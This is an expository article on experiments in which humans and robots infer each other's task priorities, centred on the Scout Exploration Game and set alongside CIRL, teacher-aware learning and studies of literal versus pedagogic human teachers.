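# Experiments in which humans and robots infer each other's values during a shared task

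## What two-way value inference means

In two-way value inference, a person and a robot working on the same task each estimate something the other has not stated outright. The robot estimates how much the person cares about each goal of the task, and the person estimates what the robot currently takes those priorities to be. If the robot misjudges the priorities, it pursues the wrong things, and the person needs to understand its mistake to correct it well. Researchers study this process in short games and teaching sessions.

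In the Scout Exploration Game, a browser game from *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a human commander accepts or rejects the plans of three simulated scouts. The paper explains the game with a scene similar to this one. A commander sends three robot scouts across unmapped ground. She wants them to investigate suspicious devices that may be bombs, and she does not much mind how long the trip takes, but the scouts do not know this. They propose routes that reach the far corner quickly and leave the devices alone, and she refuses. From the refusal, the scouts can infer that she probably cares less about speed and more about the devices than they had assumed. Before refusing, she had already learned from their proposals that they did not yet understand her priorities.

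### Values as weights

"Values" in these experiments are numbers that represent how much each goal of a task matters. The scout game has four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. A set of values is four percentages that sum to 100, so more weight on one goal leaves less for the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the choice of route. Suppose a quick route scores 8 for time and 1 for devices, a slower route scores 3 and 5, and the two score the same on everything else. The scouts begin every game with a weight of 25 per cent on each goal, so they prefer the quick route, by 2.25 points to 2. If the commander puts 60 per cent on devices and 20 per cent on time, the slower route is better, by 3.6 points to 2.2. The disagreement comes from the different weights, not from bad planning, so the scouts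 can learn something about the commander's weights even from a bare "no".

This notion of value is narrower than the everyday one, which usually covers things like honesty or loyalty that apply well beyond one job. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and describe values in the broader way, as guiding factors in individual and shared decisions. On their account, aligning a machine with human values means expressing abstract values in many different contexts and balancing the ethical and political demands of different groups. They also note a narrower usage, in which alignment means coordinating objective functions, and the scout game fits that usage. Its four percentages don't measure whether the mission is just or whom it might harm. They also aren't the participant's own priorities, since Yuan and colleagues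 assigned each player one of seven ready-made sets before the game began.

### Three sets of weights, two gaps

At any moment, such a game involves three sets of weights. The true values are the weights the person holds or has been assigned, even if they are foolish. The robot cannot see them. The robot's estimate is the set it currently attributes to the person and acts on. The person's estimate of the robot is the set the person thinks the robot is acting on.

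The commander's situation just after the first proposals might look like this (the numbers are again invented, apart from the scouts' even start):

| Goal | True values | Robot's estimate | Person's estimate of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate devices | 60 | 25 | 10 |
| Save time | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Explore the map | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Collect resources | 10 | 25 | 15 |

There is a gap between the person's true values and the scouts' estimate of them, since she gives devices a weight of 60 and the scouts give them 25. There is also a gap between that estimate and what she believes it to be. After seeing three quick routes, she concluded that the scouts give little weight to anything except speed, but they weigh all four goals evenly and the quick routes happened to score highest. Yuan and colleagues call closing both gaps "bidirectional value alignment".

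The person's estimate counts as accurate when it matches what the robot currently believes, including its mistakes, and that belief changes each time she gives feedback. She also has to act on a disagreement that she can only guess at. In the table, she would think the scouts put 50 points too few on devices when the shortfall is 35, and she might spend her next few answers correcting an excessive emphasis on speed that the scouts do not have.

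### Why one-way studies leave a gap unmeasured

Most work on robots and human preferences studies only how the robot learns what the person wants. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is a recent example. The researchers told participants that a robot handling a coffee mug should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from both a laptop and a human. Participants then answered ten questions per task about which behaviour they preferred, and the robot updated its estimate of those preferences after every answer. In some conditions an explanation named the objective the robot was still unsure about, so participants also received some information about the robot. But the study's reward score measures how well the robot learned, and it would not change if a participant finished with a mistaken idea of what the robot had understood.

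*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied the opposite direction, in which people infer a robot's objective. Its simulated self-driving car had fixed weights on features such as its distance from another car and how sharply it accelerated. People watched examples of its driving, then tried to pick which of four possible trajectories it would take. Because the car had nothing to learn from them, the experiment measures how well people infer a robot's objective but cannot show whether inferring it well would have made them better teachers.

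The evidence suggests that the two gaps do not necessarily close together, so measuring one is not enough. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) compared two ways for a robot arm to choose its questions when learning a person's preferences, such as how they like dishes put away. One robot picked whichever question would yield the most information about those preferences. The other also considered what its questions would reveal about its own learning. Ten participants taught both robots. Their ratings of how well the final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly between the two, but they found the second robot's questions clearly more revealing.

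Ten new participants could then stop teaching a dish-stacking robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned what it needed after two to four questions. With the purely information-seeking robot, people never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve questions. With the other robot, they stopped after about six. The samples are small, and I would not rely on the exact counts if they were the only evidence. Still, a study that measured only the robot's learning would have rated the two robots about equal and missed the difference in when people felt ready to stop.

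### Reward functions, IRL and CIRL

In all these studies, the weights are part of a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. The rule is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of an outcome, such as time saved or area explored. If the features are known in advance, learning what someone wants means learning the weights.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard way to infer someone's values from their behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward function and works out how to act. IRL starts from a person's actions, assumes they were the best available or close to it, and looks for a reward function that would make them so. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two problems with using IRL for value alignment. A robot that watches someone make coffee and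 adopts the inferred reward function would end up wanting coffee for itself. This first problem is easy to fix by having the robot serve the person's reward instead. The second, more serious problem is that IRL assumes efficient behaviour, so it doesn't allow for actions meant to teach. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do when the pot has been left on the heat.

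Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a formal game for two players, a human H and a robot R. Both receive the same reward at each step:

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the two players' actions, and *θ* is the parameters of the reward function, such as its weights. Only the human observes *θ*. In one example, the players make office supplies, and *θ* is the weight on paperclips, with the remaining weight on staples. Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so nobody has to specify either as a separate objective.

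Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about *θ*. To follow the human's strategy in that pair, a person has to know what the robot believes. An ideal player can work this out, because both players start with the same belief and see each other's actions. Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that good teaching requires a person to track the robot's beliefs throughout the interaction, which may be difficult or intractable given human cognitive limits. Experiments therefore have to measure how well people do this, whereas the formal game assumes they can.

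### Theory of mind at two levels

Theory of mind is the ability to infer someone's motives and beliefs from what they do. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) distinguishes it from a second-order form, which includes an awareness that others also have a theory of mind.

Yuan and colleagues give their scouts two levels of reasoning. A level-1 scout treats the commander's choices as evidence of her values. For example, if she accepts a route towards a half-explored circuit of devices, devices probably matter to her. A level-2 scout also assumes that she chooses her answers in order to teach. Given three proposals, she can answer with eight combinations of yes and no. The level-2 scout considers how each combination would have changed its estimate of her values, and supposes that she picked one that moves the estimate towards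 her real values. It therefore infers more from her answer than a level-1 scout would.

The level-2 scout models the commander as a generic person who knows how a level-1 scout updates. Nothing in the game compares that model with what the particular commander believes. Yuan and colleagues asked participants what they thought the scouts believed, and also describe this as a level-2 question, but the scouts received none of the answers. "Level 2" therefore refers both to an assumption in the robot's algorithm and to a judgement by a human player, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

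Authors also number the levels differently. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), a zeroth-order learner models the rule a teacher is trying to convey, and a first-order learner models the teacher's belief about that rule. These two levels are equivalent because the teacher always knows the rule. The interesting level is the second, where the learner models what the teacher believes about the learner. The levels here follow the scout experiment's numbering.

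### From a formal game to a two-way experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL in 2016 as a theory and tried it out on a simulated navigation problem. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) brought the framework closer to how people behave by modeling a pedagogic human, who acts to inform the robot, and a pragmatic robot, which interprets her actions with that in mind. In the same year, Huang and colleagues reversed IRL by studying what people infer about a robot. By 2021, researchers had begun to combine the two lines of work. Sanneman and Shah described communication in both directions and proposed ways to test how well a person understands a robot's reward function, while Habibian and colleagues ran their small studies with the robot arm.

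The 2022 scout experiment was therefore not the first to study inference in both directions, but it added a common scale for measuring them. Yuan and colleagues recorded the scouts' four weights throughout each game, and every second round they asked the player to set four sliders to the weights the scouts seemed to be using. They could then track both gaps through the same sessions, on the same four goals, for the 135 people in their final analysis.

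Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, extend the setting from one person and one robot to several people who take turns teaching a robot. While one person teaches, the others' beliefs about what the robot knows become outdated through no one's error. The robot therefore also estimates what the current teacher believes about it, and uses this estimate to choose a statement that corrects the teacher. In a study with 101 people, the robot came closer to learning the true reward with these statements than with no statements or with plain summaries of its belief. In the participants' own rounds of teaching, however, the tailored statements outperformed no statements but not the summaries.

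How much such experiments establish depends on what they measure, what counts as convergence, and how well the results generalize. A player can put four goals in the right order and still be far off on the weights. An estimate can stop changing without having reached the true values. The scouts had to find weights for four goals that the designers had already listed, but outside a game people often have goals that nobody has listed, or change their minds about them halfway through.

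## How the shared task hides and reveals values

The Scout Exploration Game gives the commander and her three scouts a job that neither side can do well alone. The scouts start from a base in the bottom right corner of a 20-by-20 board of tiles and have to find a safe path to a destination in the top left. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close enough to reveal them. Some tiles hold devices, and a loop of devices joined by wires is a suspicious circuit that may be a bomb. Others hold gold bricks, which the team can collect as resources.

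All four goals are worth something, but the scouts can't pursue them all fully. Going off the route to reach a circuit or a brick takes time, and how long a detour is worth making depends on the commander's weights. If the scouts guess those weights badly, they lose points but don't fail the mission, because in the game that Yuan and colleagues built, the scouts always reach the far corner and are unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake on the way.

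### Who sees what

*Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a dissertation by one of the experiment's authors, describes the player's screen. One panel shows her four assigned percentages, which she can consult throughout the game but can't change. The map in the middle fills in as the scouts explore. Below it, a score panel tracks each goal separately. The overall score is the sum of the four goal scores, weighted by the player's percentages.

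The player, who acts as commander, can't move a scout or uncover a tile herself. Yuan (2022), the experiment's first author, describes this in the dissertation *Communicative Learning* as a split in which each side holds private information that the other needs. The scouts have the map, to which the commander has no direct access, but only she knows what counts as a good mission. The scouts have no values of their own and act on their estimate of hers, so they can misunderstand her but never have an interest that conflicts with hers.

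Yuan assumes that the shared map gives the player and the scouts the same beliefs about the ground, so the scouts mainly have to learn the player's weights. But a real player might overlook a half-uncovered circuit and reject a route that suits her weights, and the scouts would treat her refusal as evidence about her values.

The commander could end the guessing by telling the scouts her four percentages, but the rules don't allow it. Yuan and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to real missions, where people's needs may be too varied to program in advance and hard to transfer because people and machines represent them differently. In the game, though, both sides already use the same four percentages. Players even report their guesses about the scouts on four sliders, and they could have used similar sliders to enter the true percentages. The experiment therefore tests how well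 values can be inferred when communication is restricted. It has no condition in which people state the values directly, so it can't show whether inference works better than asking.

### One round of the game

A round begins when the scouts observe the tiles around them and update their map. There are too many possible plans to check them all, so the scouts simulate how a shortlist would turn out on each of the four goals. They weigh the outcomes by their current estimate of the commander's values and pick the best plan. Each scout then presents its own part of the plan as a route on the map, with an explanation in some versions of the game.

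The commander accepts or rejects each of the three routes separately. The scouts use her answers to adjust their estimate, and then they move. A scout whose route she accepted follows it unless an obstacle on a newly revealed tile interrupts it. A scout whose route she rejected plans a new one with the updated weights and follows it without asking again. The scouts make proposals only when necessary and otherwise act on their latest estimate.

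Yuan and colleagues limited the scouts to one set of proposals per round so that they would have to rely on their own judgement. If the scouts could keep proposing until the commander agreed, she could refuse everything until the route she had in mind appeared, and they could complete an excellent mission without learning why she preferred those routes. Under the limit, the scouts choose the next route themselves after a refusal, and they will tend to choose well only if their estimate of her values has improved. Their choice also helps the commander judge what they have learned. If a scout that proposed a shortcut now takes a roundabout route, she has some reason to think it understood her refusal.

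The scouts always propose the plan they currently judge best. A system built only to learn would often ask about the route whose answer would teach it the most. Yuan and colleagues rejected that approach because the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are most uncertain about. A player who saw a series of such proposals might conclude that the scouts were unreliable, and she would get a misleading picture of what they thought important. When the proposals are sincere, three routes that all bypass the suspicious devices suggest that the scouts underrate devices, though a player can misread such a pattern, as the commander did earlier with the three quick routes.

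The commander's answers are ambiguous too. A route to a circuit usually uncovers new tiles along the way, so she might accept it because she cares about devices or because she cares about exploration. If there is no gold in sight, the scouts can learn little from her answers about how much she values resources. They can tell these possibilities apart only by seeing how she responds to different routes on different parts of the map, and a game of 16 rounds yields only 48 answers.

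Yuan and colleagues also estimate the game's complexity by counting the possible sequences of choices. They put the number at about 10¹²⁶ for the scouts' planning, compared with 10¹²³ for chess, and at about 10¹⁶ for the player's feedback. The first figure helps explain why a person couldn't plan the mission for the scouts. The difficulty of learning four weights depends on how clearly the available routes distinguish one set of priorities from another, and neither figure measures that difficulty.

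### Three versions of the screen

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The proposal-only group saw the routes on the map with a bare description, such as that Scout 1 proposed to follow the blue one. The brief-explanation group was also told the route's main advantage, for instance that it was in the top 1 per cent of sampled routes for saving time. The full-explanation group saw the brief explanation and a panel that described what the scout was giving up, for example that it wanted to save time at the expense of exploration and resources. The panel could also describe how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

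The scouts planned and learned in the same way in all three groups, so the explanations could improve the scouts' estimates only by leading people to give more useful answers. If the scouts in one group ended up with better estimates, the cause was either this effect or chance differences between the groups.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the familiarization test | 56 | 53 | 58 |
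| Remained after attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Remained after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average rounds of communication | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The groups played a similar number of rounds, but the full-explanation group took much longer over them. Its players spent about two minutes on each round, compared with a little over 80 seconds in the other groups. Some of the extra time presumably went into reading. Still, people who spend half as long again on each round may also look harder at the map and the routes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the additional information from the effect of the additional attention. (The round counts in the table come from the paper's account of its methods. Its complexity estimate uses an average of 18 rounds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

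### Questions during play

After responding to each set of proposals, players answered up to four kinds of question. Every round, they rated their satisfaction with the latest proposals and explanations. Every second round, they estimated the scouts' current weights. Every fifth round, they rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to have a harmful outcome. An attention check on the rules or the screen followed. In a 16-round game, each player therefore estimated the weights about eight times and reported trust only three times.

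The four sliders for the weight estimates always totalled 100 per cent, so moving one shifted the others in proportion, unless the player had locked them. If a player raised devices from 25 to 55 per cent, for example, the other three would fall from 25 to 15 each. This keeps the goals she hasn't touched in the same order, but their exact percentages may come from the interface rather than her beliefs.

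The timing also makes the question harder to answer. In Yuan and colleagues' timeline of a round, the player sets the sliders after giving feedback and before the scouts' next move. The last proposals she saw were based on the scouts' estimate from before that feedback. To report the scouts' current weights accurately, she would have to predict how her feedback had changed them.

The scouts never received the player's answers about trust or her estimates of the weights, which Yuan and colleagues used only for analysis after the game. A player who realized that the scouts were badly underrating devices could correct them only by accepting and rejecting routes. The questions may still have affected the player's own learning, since being asked every other round what the scouts think is important probably makes people consider it more carefully than they otherwise would. All the groups answered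 the same questions, so this wouldn't explain a difference between them, but it could make people in general seem more attentive to a robot's beliefs than they are.

The program that wrote the explanations used the satisfaction ratings to choose the form of later explanations, so two people in the same group could see different wording. The system did not use the ratings to estimate the commander's values.

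### Who took part

The participants were undergraduates taking psychology courses at the University of California, San Diego, and members of the psychology department's participant pool at the University of California, Los Angeles. They received course credit. They played in a web browser because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Text and videos introduced the rules and the version of the screen their group would use. Participants then took a multiple-choice test, and anyone who made a mistake had to review the material and try again. Yuan and colleagues excluded people who failed twice or took more than 20 minutes to start playing.

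After this stage, 167 students remained. The results apply to people who quickly grasped a fairly complicated set of rules, and Yuan and colleagues don't report how many students had dropped out by then. The researchers removed another 19 for failing attention checks during the game, which left 148.

They then removed 13 outliers, leaving a final sample of 135. A participant counted as an outlier if their alignment score at any stage of the game fell outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Unlike an attention check, which identifies people who weren't following the game, this rule selects people by the outcome under study, so it can change the results as well as reduce noise.

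### Playing a commander with assigned values

The researchers also drew each participant's values at random from seven sets. Four sets have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and the last gives weight to every goal except resources. Yuan and colleagues chose them to cover different types of mission. The scouts did not have this list. Their learning rule could arrive at any division of 100 per cent among the four goals, which is much harder than picking the right set from seven.

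The article describes the sets by type but does not give the percentages, although the authors deposited their data and code in Dryad, a public archive. The exact percentages would help readers judge how hard the task was. A dominant goal could have 40 per cent of the weight or 85, and a player with 85 per cent on devices would probably reveal her priorities much sooner. Some sets may also be easier to learn than others, but with 45 people in each group, an even split across the seven sets would put only six or seven people from each group on each set, too few for a reliable comparison.

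Assigning values helps researchers because they then know the right answer. If the panel gives devices 60 per cent and the scouts estimate 40, the researchers can tell that the estimate is 20 points too low without asking the player. A study of players' own priorities would lack this standard, because people often can't put a number on what they want. Random assignment also keeps a player's personality from determining her mission. Otherwise, cautious people might all choose to investigate devices, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the scouts had trouble with that goal or with cautious people. In the coffee-mug study described earlier, researchers also assigned values, by telling participants how the robot should behave.

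The drawback is that the player is acting a part, and she may act it badly. Suppose her panel gives the most weight to devices, but she finds the circuits tedious and keeps accepting quick routes. The scouts would reasonably infer that she cares about speed. Their estimate would describe her behaviour well but would be wrong when compared with the panel. The scouts' measured error can therefore include the player's own error in applying the weights, and the attention checks, which covered the rules and the screen, wouldn't necessarily catch it. Players may also have had little reason to take the part seriously, since the only reward the paper mentions is course credit, with no bonus for a high score.

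A commander with assigned priorities also never has to work out what she wants. The panel shows them as four numbers before she sees the first route, and the same numbers are there at the end of the game. Someone with her own priorities might not realize how much she minds risk until a scout proposes walking past a bomb.

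## How the robot infers the person's values from feedback

The scouts have to turn each yes or no from the commander into a change in four numbers. Yuan and colleagues' rule for this combines the two levels of reasoning described earlier. The level-2 part assumes that the commander is a fairly good teacher, but experiments with people give only mixed support for this.

### Scoring a plan

When the scouts simulate how a plan would turn out on the four goals, much of the map is still hidden. They therefore sample possible contents for the unseen tiles, run the plan on each sample and average the results. These four averages are the plan's features, *f*. The score is their weighted sum:

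*θ* · *f* = *θ*₁*f*₁ + *θ*₂*f*₂ + *θ*₃*f*₃ + *θ*₄*f*₄

Here *θ* is the scouts' current estimate of the commander's values, written as fractions of 1, so each goal starts at 0.25. Three scouts on a board of 400 tiles have (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, possible plans, so they score only a shortlist.

Because the score is a weighted sum, the scouts don't need to score a plan with every set of weights the commander might have. The average of those sets gives the same expected score, so they keep only the average. This saves a lot of computation but leaves them no record of how sure they are. They treat a weight of 0.4 for devices the same way whether they inferred it from three answers or forty.

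### The level-1 update

When the commander answers, the scouts compare plans that include the proposed route with plans that don't. They add up the features of the shortlisted plans in each group and take the difference, *d*. A positive entry in *d* means that the route helps with that goal, and a negative entry means that it gets in the way. (Plain totals also depend on how many plans fall in each group, so the comparison seems fair only if the shortlist is balanced or the scouts rescale the features.)

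The scouts then model the commander as someone who usually, but not always, picks the better option. The probability that she accepts the route is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*₁ *θ* · *d*))

The rationality coefficient *β*₁ sets how reliably the modelled commander chooses well. If it is zero, she answers at random, so the scouts can learn nothing from her. If it is large, she almost always accepts a route that raises the score and refuses one that lowers it.

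After each answer, the scouts shift their estimate *θ* in the direction that would have made the answer more probable. They add *ηβ*₁(1 − *P*)*d* after a yes and subtract *ηβ*₁*Pd* after a no, where the learning rate *η* controls the size of the step. They add up the changes from all three routes. If the resulting weights aren't all positive or don't sum to 1, the scouts replace them with the nearest set that meets both conditions.

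Unexpected answers change the scouts' estimate of the commander's values more than expected ones do. If the scouts think there is a 73 per cent chance that the commander will accept a route, a refusal moves their estimate 2.7 times as far as an acceptance would.

The model also assumes that she judges each route separately. A real commander might refuse a route to a circuit because another scout is already heading there, and the scouts could count her refusal as evidence that she doesn't care much about devices.

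### One refusal, worked through

For example, a scout might propose a quick route. In this invented case, including the route is 0.6 better for time, 0.4 worse for devices, 0.1 better for exploration and 0.3 worse for resources than leaving it out. With the goals in that order, *d* = (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.3).

At equal weights of 0.25, the gains and losses cancel, so the scouts estimate that the commander is as likely to accept as to refuse, and *P* is 0.5. With *β*₁ = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, if she refuses, the scouts subtract 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × *d*, or a tenth of *d*, from their estimate of her weights. The weight on time falls to 0.19 and the weight on exploration to 0.24, while the weight on devices rises to 0.29 and the weight on resources to 0.28.

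After a single refusal, the scouts rank devices first, then resources, exploration and time, but part of that order is accidental. Suppose the commander's true values are 0.7 for devices and 0.1 for each of the others. The scouts are right to put devices first, but she values the other three equally. Resources moved up only because the quick route missed some gold. If it had missed a little more gold and a little less of the circuit, she would probably still have refused, and the scouts would have ranked resources above devices.

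### The level-2 update

A commander may choose her answers to help the scouts estimate her values. Yuan and colleagues compare this with conversation, in which people learn from what a speaker chose not to say. For example, someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, or they would have said so.

A level-2 scout therefore works out where each possible answer would have moved a level-1 scout's estimate. It assumes that she is more likely to give an answer the closer the resulting estimate is to her true values, *θ*\*:

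*Q*(answer) ∝ exp(−*β*₂ × squared distance from the resulting estimate to *θ*\*)

The scouts scale these probabilities to sum to 1 across the possible answers. The coefficient *β*₂ works like *β*₁, but describes how reliably the commander picks the most instructive answer.

In the example, her refusal led to the estimate (0.19, 0.29, 0.24, 0.28), and an acceptance would have led to (0.31, 0.21, 0.26, 0.22). The squared distances from her true values are 0.228 and 0.324. If *β*₂ is 10, the probability of refusal is about 0.72 under the level-2 model, compared with about 0.62 under the level-1 model with the same true values. A commander who is teaching is therefore somewhat more likely to refuse this route than one who is only judging it.

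The scouts don't know *θ*\*, so they have to reason in the other direction and ask which true values would make the answer they received the most helpful one. The calculation adds an extra term to the level-1 update:

2*β*₂*η*² (*g* − *ḡ*)

Here *g* is the level-1 change for the answer she gave, before the scouts multiply it by the learning rate, and *ḡ* is the average of such changes over all the answers she could have given, weighted by each answer's probability under *Q*. The extra term therefore reflects the difference between the answer she chose and the alternatives. If *β*₂ is zero, the extra term disappears and the scouts learn at level 1.

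The average *ḡ* itself depends on the unknown *θ*\*. Yuan and colleagues get around this by using the estimate from the level-1 update as a stand-in for the true values. In the example, the extra step then has these effects:

| Goal | Start | After level-1 step | After level-2 step | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save time | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.085 | 0.10 |
| Investigate devices | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.360 | 0.70 |
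| Explore the map | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.222 | 0.10 |
| Collect resources | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.333 | 0.10 |

The overall estimate gets closer to the true values, with the distance falling from 0.52 to 0.48 to 0.43, but the accidental error on resources grows from 0.15 to 0.18 to 0.23.

With one route and two possible answers, the extra step can only continue in the direction of the level-1 step. The scouts' estimate of the commander's values moves about 2.75 times as far as it would at level 1, and a level-1 scout with a higher learning rate would reach the same estimate. With three routes, the extra step can also change how much each answer counts relative to the others, so it is no longer equivalent to raising the learning rate. The scouts still treat their first reading of the commander's answer as a guide to the truth, so if she refused because she had misread the map, the level-2 step would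 move their estimate further in the wrong direction.

The two readings can also conflict. For example, the scouts might estimate the commander's weight on devices at 0.85 when it is really 0.7, and propose a detour to a circuit. She would like the detour, so the level-1 model predicts that she will accept it. But accepting would raise their estimate further, so a commander who was teaching might refuse a route she wanted. She would do this only if she knew that the scouts overrate devices, which is an assumption of the level-2 model.

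### Do people teach in the way the robot expects?

The scouts' rule adapts an earlier algorithm from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, in which Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a learner that considers its teacher's intentions makes at least as much progress as one that doesn't. To test the idea with people, they showed each participant a map of 25 squares, coloured red for good, blue for bad and white for neutral, and asked them to teach these values to a learner. At each step, the program drew arrows showing possible moves on ten randomly chosen squares, and the participant picked the arrow that would help the learner most.

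Every participant taught the same map to two learners. The naive learner used only the chosen arrow, while the teacher-aware learner also compared it with the rejected ones. The teacher-aware learner improved significantly more on all five maps. It did less well with people than with the computer teacher it was designed for, as expected, since people teach in different ways. When a program picked the arrows at random, the teacher-aware learner had no advantage, probably because it treated random choices as deliberate, which Yuan and colleagues call over-interpretation.

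The result is encouraging for level-2 learning, but the conditions were more favourable than in the scout game. The researchers told participants to teach, and participants chose each arrow based on the learner's current map. In the scout game, the commander also has a mission to run and can't see the scouts' estimate.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. They distinguish a literal person, who simply pursues the objective, from a pedagogic one, who acts to inform the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, much as a level-1 scout does. A pragmatic robot, which they call pedagogic, assumes the person is teaching, as a level-2 scout does.

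In one example, a robot knows it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching and just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot's conclusion is far too strong.

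Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. In any game where the person and the robot receive the same payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person
2. a literal robot with a pedagogic person
3. a literal robot with a literal person
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal person

The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. If a designer doesn't know whether people will teach, wrongly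 assuming that they will is a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that they won't.

To see whether this holds for real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In the literal condition, participants earned money only for their own points. In the other condition, they knew that someone else would learn from their path and then play on a separate grid, and they received a bonus for that person's points too. Milli and Dragan then measured how often each kind of robot would have inferred the right rules from these paths.

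As the theory predicts, a pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot with people who were trying to teach. But the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even when people were trying to teach, which the theory doesn't predict. That difference was not significant, so it doesn't establish that literal robots are better with teachers, but the pragmatic robot failed to gain the advantage it was designed to have.

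One reason seems to be that people asked to teach don't always do so in the expected way. The pedagogic model described only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90 per cent, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

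Yuan and colleagues suggest that the scouts could replace their single model of all commanders with one fitted to each person over several games, but a better model of people may not be enough to improve a robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's behaviour far better than either model alone, but a robot using the mixture inferred the rules no better.

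A model of a person can get better at predicting what they do without helping the robot infer what they want. A small constructed example shows why. In it, two objectives can both lead to the same ambiguous action. One model predicts behaviour better overall but treats that action as equally likely under both objectives, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it. Another model predicts behaviour less well but treats the action as more likely under the objective that was in fact behind most of the ambiguous actions, so the robot infers more with it.

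These results come from people walking through grids, and the problem may be milder in the scout game. A commander will often refuse a bad route whether she is judging it or teaching, so the two models will often predict the same answer. The scouts' estimates improved during the games in the 2022 experiment, but the article reports no group that played with level-1 scouts, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assuming that the commander was teaching.

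### Proposing the best plan or the most revealing one

The routes the scouts propose to the commander also affect what they can learn. They propose the plan they currently rate best, rather than the most informative one, so that she can see their current assessment and has less reason to distrust them.

The choice limits what the scouts learn. They will usually expect the commander to accept a plan they rate highly, so her acceptance changes their estimate very little. A sincere proposal is also unlikely to expose an error that doesn't affect which plan is best. In the earlier choice between a quick route and a slower one that investigated more devices, the slower route is better for a commander who puts 60 per cent of the weight on devices and 20 per cent on time. Scouts who estimate those weights at 35 and 15 per cent would also prefer the slower route. They would propose it and she would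 accept, which would give them little sign that they were underrating devices by 25 percentage points.

A robot can instead create situations in which the person's next action reveals more about their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a robot that steers people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would act differently. The robot predicts the person's next action under each goal it is considering and adds up the differences between every pair of predictions. A high total means that the action will reveal a lot about the goal. After seeing the action, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the goals under which that action was likely.

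The researchers tried this in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 meals and only the person knows which. Suppose the ingredients on the counter could make either a salad or a stew. The robot could guess wrong if it started filling the bowl or the pan, so it fetches the remaining ingredients that both meals need and leaves the person to make the next move that distinguishes them. If she puts the kale in the pan, the robot can infer that she is making stew.

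The robot looks four moves ahead, considering its own options and the person's likely replies in turn. It favours actions that fit many recipes and lead to informative replies. The researchers found that it needed both criteria. A robot that considered only how many recipes an action would fit predicted the meal well but wasted steps, while one that considered only informativeness predicted the meal poorly.

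A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody wasted a move. The researchers compared their robot with three others, over all 30 recipes and three trials:

| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, allowing for earlier actions | 0.70 |
| Largest expected gain in information | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which acts on the most likely goal | 11.0 |

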